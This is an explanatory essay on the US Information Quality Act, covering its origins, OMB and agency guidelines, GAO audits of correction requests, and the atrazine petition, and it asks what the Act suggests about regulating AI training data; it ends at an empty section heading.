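# Can legal data-quality mandates govern what AI systems learn? Lessons from the Information Quality Act

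## What the Information Quality Act is and why it bears on AI training data

The Information Quality Act is a two-sentence law that the United States Congress passed in December 2000. It required federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they give to the public, and to let people affected by that information ask for corrections. Congress gave the law no title, and lawyers have also called it the Data Quality Act, or Section 515, after its place in the spending law that included it.

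The idea behind the Information Quality Act is hard to oppose. "Who can argue with the idea that data should be correct?" asked Rena Steinzor, a law professor and critic of the Act, in Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations*. It is less clear whether requiring good data improves what people build on it, such as the regulations and health advice that agencies issue. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems learn their behavior from training examples, and legislators in several countries have started to write rules about those examples. Agencies have worked under the Act for more than two decades, so it offers some evidence. The comparison has one large flaw, though, because the Act binds government bodies that publish information, while private companies gather most AI training data and never publish it.

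### What the Act requires

The Information Quality Act's first sentence, in the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 106-554*, directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' budgets and regulations, to issue guidelines by September 30, 2001. The guidelines must help agencies ensure and maximize the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they disseminate to the public.

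The second sentence says that OMB's guidelines must require each agency to issue its own guidelines within a year. Each agency must also create "administrative mechanisms" through which affected persons can "seek and obtain correction" of information that does not comply with OMB's guidelines. It must periodically report to OMB the number and subject of the accuracy complaints it receives and how it handled them.

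Under the correction clause, an affected person can obtain a correction where information "does not comply with the guidelines", which is a different test from whether the information is false. An accurate figure could fail because the agency never explained its method. The officials who write the guidelines therefore largely decide what counts as an error.

The Information Quality Act does not define quality, objectivity, utility, or integrity, so OMB had to write the definitions. It sets no penalty for an agency that publishes poor information or rejects a valid request for correction. It also does not mention courts, and judges have mostly declined to infer a legal remedy from it.

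### How it became law

Jim Tozzi, an economist, drafted the Act. He spent some twenty years in government, much of it reviewing other agencies' regulations, then left OMB in 1983 to advise companies on challenging them. In 1996 he founded the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a think tank that takes money from trade associations and private firms. "There's no doubt that we were funded by industry," Tozzi said in the Sunlight Foundation's *Massachusetts case may give new teeth to the Information Quality Act* (2019), adding that the Center could not have proposed a one-sided law.

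The Center's first outline, from November 1997, was much stronger than the law Congress eventually passed. According to *Truth and Science Betrayed* (McGarity, Shapiro and colleagues, 2005), a report that calls for the Act's repeal, independent experts would have reviewed complaints, and courts could have made an agency conform to the standards or withdraw the material. The outline also covered contractors and any federally funded study. In a 1998 report, a House committee took up part of the plan and urged OMB to write quality rules for information from federally funded outside bodies.

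In April 2000, OMB told Representative Jo Ann Emerson, a Missouri Republican, that it was "not convinced" that uniform new rules would add much. It also said that administering them could consume significant agency resources. *The Information Quality Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Copeland 2006), reproduces the letter. Eight months later, Emerson's amendment required OMB to act anyway, though the amendment was weaker by then. Paul Noe, an OMB official, recalled on a 2002 panel that the word "regulation" became "guidelines" after the Clinton administration apparently raised a concern (published as Noe, Anderson and colleagues 2003, *Learning to Live With the Data Quality Act*).

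Congress passed the amendment as a rider, a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject. It was in a spending bill of more than 700 pages, between a clause on the Gerald R. Ford museum and one on cost-of-living allowances. Congress held no hearings on it and did not debate it.

Some of the Act's supporters deny that it came from nowhere. Kelly (2018), in *A Closer and More Current Look at the "Information Quality Act"*, points out that the text requires OMB to act under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, which already made OMB responsible for overseeing the quality of what agencies publish and which has a long legislative record. Kelly was the Center's general counsel for nearly twenty years and worked on the Act with congressional staff. The point about the text is fair, and it matters legally because the 1995 law's phrase "rules, regulations, or procedures" gives some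 support to treating the guidelines as binding. But a record of debates in 1995 cannot show that the members who voted for the spending bill in 2000 knew they were creating a right to correction.

Critics trace the Act to a fight over secondhand smoke. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drafted a risk assessment that classed secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen. EPA had no power to regulate smoke indoors, but tobacco companies feared that other authorities and private employers would ban smoking in response to the assessment. McGarity and colleagues cite company papers as evidence that Philip Morris paid Tozzi to organize other industries that EPA's risk assessments threatened. A later contract request, for up to $780,000 over a year, covered work to make agencies carry out the "data access and data quality provisions" that Tozzi believed Congress had already endorsed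 in 1998. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes a Philip Morris campaign that included drafting language for the new laws with other companies.

Tozzi told Washington Monthly in 2004 that the idea was originally his, and that industries other than tobacco wanted it too. In *Policy Entrepreneurs* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), Bruce Levinson, an officer of the Center, cites a book on lobbying that drew on interviews with people familiar with the Act's development. The interviews indicated that no client paid Tozzi to develop the amendment, though the book also reports that he consulted clients on its wording. The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests. Philip Morris paid for the wider data-quality campaign, and Tozzi may well have written the rider on his own time, with his clients' advice.

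### The case for the Act

The best argument for the Act also comes from the smoke dispute. An EPA report with no legal force could cost an industry as much as a regulation could. If EPA had proposed a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 would have required it to publish the proposal with its scientific basis, invite comments and answer them, and the companies could then have sued. The companies had no such general guarantees when EPA issued a report.

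The web made this more common. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness complained in *Use of the Internet as a "Backdoor" Federal Register* that agencies were posting studies without the review that formal notices receive, though the studies could affect a company's sales or stock value. Its example was an EPA database of industrial facilities, to which the agency planned to add a "toxicity weighting factor". Tozzi sued, and EPA agreed to leave the factor out. Noe made the same argument from inside government, telling the 2002 panel that "regulation by information" was becoming the norm.

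Sidney Shapiro, one of the Act's most persistent critics, partly agreed. He said on that panel that Congress had acted because no general mechanism existed for checking data outside rulemaking, and that the Act should apply only outside rulemaking. He was harsher later, in *The Case Against The IQA* (Shapiro, 2005), which called the law "a solution in search of a problem" and argued that agencies already had procedures for correcting errors. He relied on research by Wendy Wagner, another law professor, who had found few cases of agencies using unreliable science. Mark Greenwood, a lawyer who had proposed a correction process before the Act existed, replied in the same magazine that the Act was "a good-government law" in the tradition of the Freedom of Information Act.

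Wagner's finding weakens the claim that bad data was widespread. It weakens the procedural complaint less, because one wrong report can harm a company even if the others are accurate. In 2000, neither side could show that a right to request corrections would make the reports more accurate.

### How a language model learns from data

People read an agency report and act on it, but a computer program uses AI training data to adjust a model, so nobody needs to read the data.

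A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first pretrain it on a collection of text, called a corpus. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model estimate, at each point in a passage, how likely every possible token is to come next. They usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69; at 0.9, it is about 0.11. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process over the whole corpus.

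This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. If "Lyon" appeared often enough in the corpus, the same arithmetic would train the model to output "Lyon". The model learns grammar, facts, common mistakes and prejudices in the same way, and they end up spread across its parameters rather than stored as entries that someone could later look up and amend.

Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that it had pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A token of English is roughly three-quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 200,000 years to read an English corpus of that size. Developers therefore choose and clean pretraining data mostly with software. Much of this data comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages.

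Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data. Developers train the model further on examples of the behavior they want, such as good answers to questions, or on scores that people or other models give to its answers. They may also add specialized material. *AI Training Data Transparency*, a 2025 brief from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, gives the example of training a chatbot for doctors on peer-reviewed medical articles. People can inspect a good share of a fine-tuning set, so a legal standard of accuracy is at least workable there. A regulator could check 36 trillion tokens only through samples and statistics.

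### Three kinds of legal duty

Laws about training data rely mainly on three tools, and the Act has a version of each. One is a quality duty, which requires data to meet a standard such as accuracy or representativeness. The Act's command to maximize quality and the European Union's requirement for data used to develop high-risk AI systems are both examples. A quality duty can work only if someone can say what good data is for a given purpose.

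A disclosure duty requires an organization to publish or report facts about its data, but not to improve the data. The Act's disclosure duty is limited to the complaint reports that agencies send to OMB. California passed a more extensive disclosure law for AI in 2024. JCOTS describes it as requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets covering twelve items, including who owns the data and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

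A correction right lets an affected person get wrong information corrected, but it depends on that person noticing the error. The Act's request procedure is the prime example. A Virginia bill that failed in 2025 combined disclosure with a related right that would have let members of the public ask developers to delete training data.

The difference between agencies and AI companies complicates all three tools. Lisa Bero, a health researcher and co-author of the Philip Morris study, objected in UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005) that the Act held government research to a standard that did not apply to industry research. This was slightly overstated, since OMB's guidelines cover an outside study once an agency endorses or relies on it. But the asymmetry is far larger in AI, where private developers hold most of the data. JCOTS noted in 2025 that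 little is known about what data they use, because they had no duty to document their training process. More is known about public datasets, in which outsiders have found toxic text, copyrighted work and photographs of people's identity documents.

Publication also helps the Act's correction procedure work. A published report alerts the people it affects, records the exact words in dispute and gives the agency a text to amend. Someone whom a chatbot describes wrongly has only the chatbot's answer, and cannot tell which of billions of training documents caused the error, or whether any single document did. The company that receives the complaint may not know either.

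## How agencies carried out the Act

Congress left the definitions to OMB, which set them out in *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002). The document gave each agency until October 1, 2002, to publish its own guidelines. OMB wanted agencies to apply the guidelines in a "common-sense and workable manner" and to weigh the cost of better information against the benefit, so a statistics bureau and a safety regulator could set different standards.

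### What counts as good information

OMB divided quality into utility, objectivity and integrity. Utility means that information is useful to its intended users, including the public. Objectivity means that information is accurate, reliable and unbiased, and that the agency presents it clearly, completely and in context. Integrity means that information is secure from unauthorized changes, so a wrong figure on a well-protected server has integrity even though it lacks objectivity.

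An agency can show that information is objective by pointing to peer review, in which outside specialists examine the work. OMB presumes that results are objective if they have passed a formal, independent, external review, such as a scientific journal's. Anyone who disputes such a study must make a "persuasive showing" against it. But OMB did not fully trust journals, citing a researcher who had falsified results published in *Science* and an analysis that found little evidence that peer review improves papers.

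Influential information has to meet a further test. Information is influential if the agency can reasonably determine that it has a "clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must then be open enough about its data and methods that a qualified outsider could repeat the analysis and get similar results. The agency does not have to repeat the analysis itself or rerun the original experiments. OMB noted, for example, that nobody could replicate the radiation exposures after Chernobyl. OMB thought this openness would help catch errors, but that its larger benefit was letting the public see how much a result depended on the agency's choice of method.

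The same study can move from the ordinary standard to the stricter one when an agency uses it for something more important. In OMB's example, two agencies release five peer-reviewed studies that nobody expects to influence policy. In 2005, one of the agencies decides to base a far-reaching regulation on them. Before it proposes the regulation, it must check whether an outsider could reproduce the results.

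The reproducibility test has a large exception. Agencies may withhold data or computer models to protect privacy, trade secrets or intellectual property. If they do, they must run "especially rigorous robustness checks", such as testing whether a statistic changes under a different method. They must always disclose their data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions.

In December 2004, OMB issued its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review*, which required executive agencies to have independent specialists review all influential scientific information released after June 16, 2005. *Information Quality Act* (2015), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, summarizes the rule. Agencies can choose the form of most reviews, but the bulletin is stricter about "highly influential" assessments, including those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in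 a year. Agencies must also post their review plans online. Peer review takes place before publication, whereas requests for correction usually come afterwards.

These standards apply only to information that an agency disseminates, and OMB defined dissemination as distribution to the public that the agency initiates or sponsors. The definition leaves out press releases, archival records, public filings, letters to individuals, replies to freedom-of-information requests, findings in cases against specific parties, and information that agencies share only with one another. A scientist with a federal grant can publish without meeting the guidelines unless the agency orders the publication or has the authority to approve it first. The guidelines still apply if the agency later relies on the paper.

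Officials have used these exclusions to reject requests for correction. In 2011 a private citizen asked the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to change its record of where Tropical Storm Kirsten came ashore in Mexico in 1966. According to GAO, the agency replied that the record was archival because it dated from before October 2002, so the agency did not have to decide where the storm had landed.

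### One request, from filing to appeal

OMB added the words "where appropriate" to the Act's correction clause. It required agencies to make only the corrections they considered appropriate for the nature and timeliness of the information. Agencies could also reject correction requests made in bad faith or without justification. But OMB required each agency to set deadlines for its replies and to offer an appeal. The office that published the information was not supposed to control both the first reply and the appeal.

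On March 10, 2004, a group of property-industry associations used the procedure to challenge an EPA notice in the Federal Register, which said that certain ways of dividing an apartment building's water bill did not encourage tenants to save water. The associations disputed this for one method, in which the landlord splits the bill by a formula instead of metering each apartment. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2006), the first of its two audits, traced what happened to the challenge.

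EPA's guidelines set a goal of 90 days for a first reply and another 90 for an appeal. EPA took 146 days to reply and, after the associations appealed, 323 days to decide the appeal. A panel of three senior executives reviewed the appeal, and the agency waited for a related study already under way. The study did not show that the disputed billing system encouraged conservation, so EPA denied the appeal on September 28, 2005, more than eighteen months after the original request. EPA gained better evidence for its statement, though it would have had the study anyway. GAO found that the time taken was not unusual for EPA.

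In May 2004 a nonprofit group representing public employees, together with one federal employee, asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to correct what they said were errors in its plans for protecting the Florida panther, including its definition of the animal's habitat and its population estimates. The Service answered the request within its limit of 45 business days, but took more than seven and a half months to answer an appeal, for which its guidelines allowed 15 business days. In March 2005 it suspended a draft conservation strategy, corrected other documents and reissued the panther section of its recovery plan for public comment.

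The panther errors were in peer-reviewed research, so the presumption of objectivity did not protect them. According to GAO, people had identified the errors before the request, but the request was a formal complaint that the Service had to answer.

### What GAO found

GAO carried out its first audit between March 2005 and July 2006. It read the reports that agencies had sent to OMB, examined requests and appeals, and interviewed officials at 17 agencies. Agencies had reported more than 24,000 requests for fiscal 2003 (October 2002 to September 2003) and only 62 for fiscal 2004.

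Nearly all of this decline came from agencies reclassifying requests. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had counted 24,433 requests to correct flood insurance maps. With OMB's approval, it then stopped counting such requests and handled them under a procedure that predated the Act. Two other agencies made similar changes for routine fixes. GAO therefore focused mainly on 80 "substantive" requests, which disputed scientific or other complex information.

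For its second audit, which covered fiscal 2010 to 2014, GAO searched the websites of 30 agencies. Two analysts separately classified each request and reply, then resolved their differences. They found 87 requests, 61 of them sent to the Interior Department, EPA, and the Department of Health and Human Services. This is probably an undercount, because eight agencies' websites together showed 12 fewer requests than those agencies had reported to OMB.

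| | Fiscal 2003–2004 (GAO) | Fiscal 2010–2014 (GAO) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80, substantive only | 87, of all kinds |
| Largest group of requesters | Businesses and trade groups (44) | Trade associations and advocacy groups (50) |
| Corrected fully or partly | 22 | 26 |
| Not corrected | 48 | 59 |
| Pending | 10 | 2 |
| Appeals | 39 | 19 |
| Appeals leading to a change | 8 | 0 |

(The 22 corrections in the first period include only seven from appeals, because GAO's breakdown by agency has one fewer than its count of appeals.)

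Businesses, trade groups and other profit-oriented organizations filed more than half of the substantive requests in the first period. They also filed 25 of the 39 appeals, four of which led to changes. Private citizens filed seven appeals and won changes in three, but these numbers are too small to conclude much about which group agencies treated more favorably. It is harder to tell who used the procedure later because the second audit put trade associations and advocacy groups in one category. That category includes both the Western Energy Alliance, which represents more than 450 oil and gas companies, and the Washington Area Bicyclist Association.

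The outcome categories don't show exactly what requesters obtained. A "partial" correction could be a clearer sentence or an extra heading, and GAO found that agencies typically didn't change the disputed data when they made one. Of the 59 requests that produced no correction, 15 went to another procedure, such as the comment period on a proposed regulation. Some of those requesters may have got an answer there.

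Agencies were much more willing to fix simple mistakes. The National Archives corrected or clarified 16 of the 20 items that people complained about in 2003 and 2004, all of them simple. In December 2010 a private citizen told the Patent and Trademark Office that it had filed some patent images under the wrong number, and the office replaced them within two weeks. In cases like this, an official can check the record to see whether the requester is right. In a dispute over methods, such as how to estimate a panther population, the agency must choose between them, and it has usually defended one already.

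### Why there were so few requests

Substantive requests averaged 40 a year in the first audit. In the second, requests that questioned an agency's data or its interpretation averaged about 13 a year. The categories are not identical, and OMB has warned against reading trends into the counts because agencies keep changing how they classify requests. Still, both numbers are small for a government that publishes so much. The Act may have done little, or agencies may have started to check information more carefully before publishing it because they knew someone might challenge it.

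Officials favored the second explanation. In interviews for the 2015 audit, EPA staff told GAO that the agency's data had become "more robust" because the agency considered a wider range of views and reviewed information it might otherwise have missed. Interior officials thought the guidelines gave "teeth" to their quality requirements. OMB staff argued that the number of corrections reflected only a small part of the benefit, since the main purpose was to review information before its release.

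This is plausible, but it is weak evidence. The officials were describing a program they ran, and they gave no measurements of error rates before and after 2002. They probably could not have, because officials had told GAO for the earlier audit that their agencies had no way to measure how corrections affected the quality of information. The peer review bulletin makes it harder still to credit the correction procedure, because compulsory review by outside experts could explain any improvement in agencies' science after 2005, even if nobody had ever filed a request.

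The low numbers may have other causes. Many people may not have known that the procedure existed. In 2006 GAO found no mention of the Act on the websites of 44 independent agencies. Of the 19 agencies known to have guidelines, only four linked to them from their home pages. In 2015 the Defense Department's website still lacked the required instructions for filing a request. A former head of OMB's regulatory office told GAO that the Act lost most of its momentum after several federal courts held that they could not review agencies' decisions under it.

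The counts therefore cannot settle the question. They show that requests did not swamp the agencies, as some had feared, but a petition over the weedkiller atrazine counts the same as a complaint about a misfiled patent. GAO also pointed out that a request could influence whether or when an agency starts to write a regulation. If an agency dropped a plan after receiving a request, the published statistics would not show it.

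The cost is just as uncertain. Agency officials told GAO that the work had not been overly burdensome, but none of the agencies GAO visited had recorded the staff time. The only cost anyone could document was a $170,000 contract at the Labor Department for a system to track requests. Staff at four agencies put the cost of handling requests at "many thousands of dollars", because biologists, toxicologists, engineers and managers all had to take part. The Fish and Wildlife Service considered tracking its costs but decided that a tracking system would be too expensive.

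Nine years later, GAO asked six agencies about their workload, and none had figures. EPA officials could say only that a reply might take up an appreciable part of one employee's time during busy periods. Congress had provided no money for the work, so specialists had to answer requests alongside their other duties.

### Changes since 2019

OMB staff told GAO in 2015 that they did not want to impose time limits on agencies, and that a slow reply could be a sign of a thorough review. OMB reversed this position in April 2019, when its memorandum *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* gave agencies 120 days to answer a request, or longer if the requester agreed. Agencies had to address the requester's arguments point by point and show OMB a draft of each reply before sending it. The memorandum also told agencies not to leave an appeal solely to the people who had handled the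 original request.

These changes could produce quicker and fuller answers, but the agency, rather than an independent judge, still decides whether its own information is wrong. The changes also did not make counts of requests more reliable. Counts since 2019 still come from agencies' websites and their reports to OMB, two sources that disagreed in the second audit.

In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which lists nine features of good science, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty, and unbiased peer review. It also requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, subject to legal limits. Its definition of "influential" closely follows OMB's from 2002. The main novelty is enforcement by a senior appointee in each agency, who oversees complaints that staff have broken the rules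 and can have scientific information corrected.

Few scientists would dispute the nine features, but thousands signed an open letter against the order, mainly because it lets political appointees decide when research has fallen short. Agency officials also judged complaints under the 2002 guidelines, but those complaints usually came from outside government and left a public record of the request and the reply. An appointee who can correct scientific information on internal grounds has more power over it than an outside requester had.

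Congress may also expand the Act. The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (H.R. 6329) would require OMB, and then the agencies, to rewrite their guidelines. When writing regulations and guidance, agencies would have to rely on the "best reasonably available" influential information that is fit for its purpose. The 2002 guidelines mostly govern what agencies publish, so a duty covering what they rely on would extend the Act's scope.

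The bill would also require agencies to publish the "critical factual material" behind each regulation or guidance document no later than when they issue it. When an agency invites comments on a proposal, it would have to let people comment on this material too. An agency could withhold material for reasons such as privacy, copyright or cost, but it would have to explain why. Affected people could use the Act's correction procedure to challenge influential information that an agency has disseminated and used to support a regulation or guidance document.

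In 2002, OMB told agencies to adopt or adapt a "best available" science standard, taken from a 1996 drinking water law, for analyses of risks to health, safety and the environment. The bill would extend a similar standard to economic, demographic and other evidence. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, therefore slightly overstated the change when he told the House that the bill would for the first time require agencies to use the best reasonably available information, according to the Congressional Record (2026) for February 23. Timmons also argued that the bill would keep many disputes out of court, but it could bring more of them there, since companies can already sue over regulations and the published material would give them more to challenge.

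The U.S. Congress text authorizes no additional money and provides no penalty for agencies or right to sue over a rejected request. Agencies would have to check and publish more evidence with their current staff, though nobody has measured how much staff time the existing procedure takes.

The House passed H.R. 6329 on February 24, 2026, by 362 votes to 1, with 69 members not voting (Congressional Record, 2026). It had passed a similar bill by 377 to 4 in the previous Congress, but that bill never became law. The Senate referred H.R. 6329 to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the next day. Congress Docket's tracking page, *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

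## The atrazine petition and the strategic use of correction requests

Counts of requests cannot show whether any request changed a decision, so critics and defenders of the Act have argued largely from cases. The best known is about atrazine, a weedkiller that American farmers use mainly on corn. The Washington Post made it a main example in a 2004 article on the Act, according to Legal Planet's *Atrazine in drinking water* (2009). In 2002, EPA was reviewing whether atrazine could stay on the market. On November 25, less than two months after agencies' guidelines under the Act were due, three groups asked EPA to state that it had no reliable evidence that atrazine disrupts animals' hormones.

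### The finding and the petitioners

EPA had published the disputed passages that April, in an assessment of atrazine's risks to wildlife. They described experiments by Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who exposed frogs to very low concentrations of atrazine. Some frogs developed several testes, or had ovarian tissue inside their testes. Hayes also reported a tenfold fall in testosterone and suggested that atrazine increases aromatase, an enzyme that converts testosterone into estrogen.

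EPA wrote that these results raised concerns but that it had "no conclusive evidence" of harm to reproduction, and it called for more tests. It was also cautious about a study of hormones in largemouth bass, which it classed as supplemental because the results varied so much.

Syngenta, atrazine's main manufacturer, had hired Hayes to review studies for EPA's decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chemical Industry Pressures EPA to Protect Herbicide, not Wildlife* (2004) gives his side of what followed. Hayes found damage in frogs at one-thirtieth of the level allowed in drinking water, and left the company's panel because he feared it was suppressing his results. The two remaining members said they could not replicate the results, but both had trouble raising the frogs, and one had put too much atrazine in the water. At least four other research teams reported effects like his.

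Three groups signed the petition: the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, the Kansas Corn Growers Association and the Triazine Network, a coalition of more than 1,000 farm associations and farmers formed to respond to EPA's review. They said that restrictions on atrazine would hurt growers and that the publicity was already hurting them. Syngenta did not sign, although McGarity and colleagues list atrazine's makers among the petitioners. The company was still close to the effort. The Post reported that it "turned to the Data Quality Act" and to Jim Tozzi when conflicting studies left the question at a standoff. Tozzi's organization, the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, reprinted the passage in *'Data Quality' Law Is Nemesis Of Regulation* (2004).

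### The argument about validated tests

The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Request for Correction of Information Contained in the Atrazine Environmental Risk Assessment* (2002) based its main argument on the guidelines' requirement that information be reliable. It cited a federal committee on toxicology testing, to which EPA belonged, that had said scientists must validate a new test method before using it to support a regulatory decision. Validation includes showing that the method gives consistent results within one laboratory and between several. The argument did not depend on finding a mistake in Hayes's measurements.

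EPA had already acknowledged in April 2002 that it had not approved any test for hormonal effects in wildlife. Several candidates were still in trials. The petitioners concluded that no reliable evidence could exist, however many studies found an effect. They asked EPA to write that "there is no reliable evidence that atrazine causes endocrine effects in the environment", and that there could be none until someone had validated the tests. (Endocrine effects are effects on hormones.)

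The conclusion does not follow from the premises. The premises show only that EPA had no results from an officially validated test, but a method can give a sound result before a committee certifies it. Hayes had also published in *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, so under OMB's guidelines his results were presumed to be objective.

If EPA could not use results from unvalidated tests, it also could not use the failed replications by Syngenta's panel. It would then have had no usable evidence of harm or of safety, and farmers would have continued spraying atrazine.

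### What EPA decided

EPA replied on January 30, 2003, in a two-page letter described in *Data Quality's First Test* by OMB Watch, a nonprofit that monitored the White House Office of Management and Budget. EPA said it would treat the request as a comment on its draft decision about atrazine. It considered it "inappropriate" to add the sentence the petitioners wanted and said it could not find the passage they were contesting.

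In a longer response to comments, EPA rejected the claim that the Act requires validated tests. EPA said it would consider earlier data if they allowed sound scientific judgments, and would not reject data "merely because they were not developed in accordance with suggested protocols". In the interim decision, which it approved on January 31, EPA also said it did not "have evidence to state that there is no reliable evidence" of hormonal effects.

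But EPA wrote in the same decision that its assessment did not suggest treating hormone disruption as "a regulatory endpoint at this time", meaning an effect that an agency uses to set limits on a chemical. EPA wanted "more definitive testing" once it had suitable protocols. Some later accounts quote EPA as saying hormone disruption was not a "legitimate regulatory endpoint at this time", but the January sentence that the Union of Concerned Scientists reproduces does not include "legitimate".

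EPA issued a revised decision on October 31, 2003, and atrazine stayed on the market. The European Union banned it the same month. Legal Planet dates the end of the American re-registration to 2006, when EPA found a "reasonable certainty" that combined exposure to atrazine and related chemicals would not harm people. Although the petitioners lost the legal argument, they got much of the practical result they wanted.

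### Whether the petition caused the decision

The Union of Concerned Scientists says EPA adopted the petitioners' reasoning and cites the Post's report that the petition supplied the main rationale for re-registering atrazine. Sidney Shapiro told a House subcommittee that the tactic "appears to have succeeded" because EPA apparently intended to seek more data (Shapiro (2005), in *Testimony of Sidney A. Shapiro*).

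The timing weakens this argument. Seven months before the petition, EPA had called for more testing and acknowledged that it had no approved protocols. The Triazine Network had also raised the lack of validated tests in its ordinary comments on the review, so EPA would have had to deal with that objection even without the Act.

Tozzi offered another explanation in the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Tozzi Response*. An outside panel convened by EPA found "serious design or methodological flaws" in all the field studies it reviewed, and EPA had reached a similar view months earlier. On this account, the Act only made EPA apply scientists' usual standards in public. But Tozzi overstated the finding when he announced that "all studies" on atrazine were flawed. The sentence he quotes covers only field studies, and Hayes had also reported laboratory results.

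Syngenta may have influenced EPA more directly than through the petition. According to the Post's reporting, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, company representatives and EPA officials met privately and worked out a plan that avoided tighter restrictions. Even OMB Watch, which strongly opposed the petition, credited it with only minor changes in EPA's presentation, and that seems the most defensible estimate. The petition probably made EPA's wording more hesitant, but there is little evidence that EPA would otherwise have restricted atrazine.

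### Later filings, and atrazine in 2026

The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness and the Kansas Corn Growers Association tried again in June 2004, this time at the National Toxicology Program, which prepares the federal government's Report on Carcinogens. With three other farm groups, they asked the program to withdraw a notice that it would review 21 substances, including atrazine, for possible listing. They objected that the notice described two conflicting review procedures, an issue that had no bearing on whether atrazine causes cancer. Chen's *Lobbying for Cancer* reports that the next edition was more than a year late while officials considered ten industry complaints. It is not clear how much of the delay those complaints caused.

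Some petitioners used the procedure to protect atrazine's approval, but a private citizen used it to challenge the chemical's re-registration, complaining that EPA had not followed the quality guidelines. EPA replied that it had reviewed an extensive body of the best available science.

In July 2019 the Center sent EPA an "IQA Alert" about a new draft assessment of atrazine's ecological risks. Five months later EPA (2019) declined to consider it. EPA explained that the guidelines did not provide for alerts, but the main reason was that the public could already comment on the draft. EPA had received more than 100,000 comments, including the Center's. It said that the correction procedure was not meant as a "duplicative conduit for public input", and that the Center could file a request after the final decision.

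In its refusal letter to Tozzi, EPA also said it would consider protecting aquatic plants only where atrazine averaged 15 micrograms per liter of water over 60 days. This was less strict than the level of 3.4 that EPA's scientists had calculated in 2016. EPA later described the higher figure as a policy decision rather than a scientific one.

The change followed requests from Syngenta and the National Corn Growers Association, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Newly Published Study* (2026), a press release from an environmental group that wants atrazine banned. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Political Officials Pressured EPA Scientists to Undermine Scientific Studies* (2022) reports that political officials told EPA scientists to exclude key studies and that the scientists refused. Whoever was responsible, the industry got a much weaker limit without winning a request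 for correction.

EPA confirmed the weaker limit in 2020, and environmental groups sued. The agency then reconsidered the limit and, after an outside peer review, settled on 9.7 micrograms (EPA, 2024). The Center for Biological Diversity expects EPA to reapprove atrazine in 2027.

The Fish and Wildlife Service made that easier in spring 2026, when it concluded that atrazine was unlikely to jeopardize any of the 543 protected species it examined. EPA had found in 2021 that atrazine was likely to harm more than 1,000 species, according to Agri-Pulse's *Fish and Wildlife Service says atrazine unlikely to jeopardize endangered species*. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because a chemical can harm individual animals without threatening their species' survival.

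California regulators, by contrast, said in October 2026 that they intended to list atrazine as a known carcinogen, according to SEJ's *As EPA Shrugs, California Designates Atrazine Weed Killer As Cancer Risk* (2026). The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic the year before. Environmental groups also sued EPA in October 2026 for failing to finish water quality standards for atrazine that it began in 1999, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump EPA's Failure to Cut Pesticide Pollution in Waterways* (2026).

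### How a demand for quality becomes a demand for proof

Under any quality duty, someone has to decide which evidence is good enough. The atrazine petitioners proposed to accept only results from validated methods, which would have left EPA with no usable results until several laboratories had finished testing the methods. Few university researchers can pay for that testing, but a manufacturer can, and it can also pay for new studies, criticism of other people's studies, and lawyers. If the new results conflict with the old ones, the company can cite the conflict as a reason to wait.

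Atrazine stayed on sale in the meantime, so delay favored Syngenta and the farmers who relied on the herbicide. But a company waiting for permission to sell a new pesticide would lose money if the same demand for better evidence delayed its approval.

A demand for more proof is not always a stalling tactic. Farmers would be hurt if EPA restricted a useful chemical because of a result that later proved wrong. Shapiro objects that petitioners treat incomplete information as poor information. Congress wrote many environmental laws to let agencies act before the evidence was complete. If the Act lets a company have incomplete evidence thrown out, it changes those laws in a way Congress never debated.

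McGarity and colleagues add that agencies normally weigh all the studies together and give the weaker ones less influence. But petitioners can attack studies one by one until too little is left to support a decision. Tozzi said the strategy was to "pick out bullet point pieces of information" and take them to the agency. OMB encouraged another version of this strategy in its first report to Congress on the Act, suggesting that requesters might do better to challenge an agency's "inadequate treatment of uncertainty" than the accuracy of its information.

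Wendy Wagner, the law professor who found few cases of agencies using unreliable science, titled a 2003 article "Importing *Daubert* to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act". The title compares the Act to *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court case that made federal judges responsible for excluding unreliable expert testimony. Shapiro cites the article in arguing that pesticide law does not stop EPA from considering a study done before the agency approved a test protocol.

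In another article that year, Wagner set aside cases in which companies or their contractors had fabricated data to get a permit or license. Only a few examples of bad regulatory science remained, and nearly all were disputed. This is awkward for the Act's supporters, because Congress aimed the correction procedure at what agencies publish, while much of the clearest misconduct was in data that companies had submitted.

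### The catalogue of strategic uses

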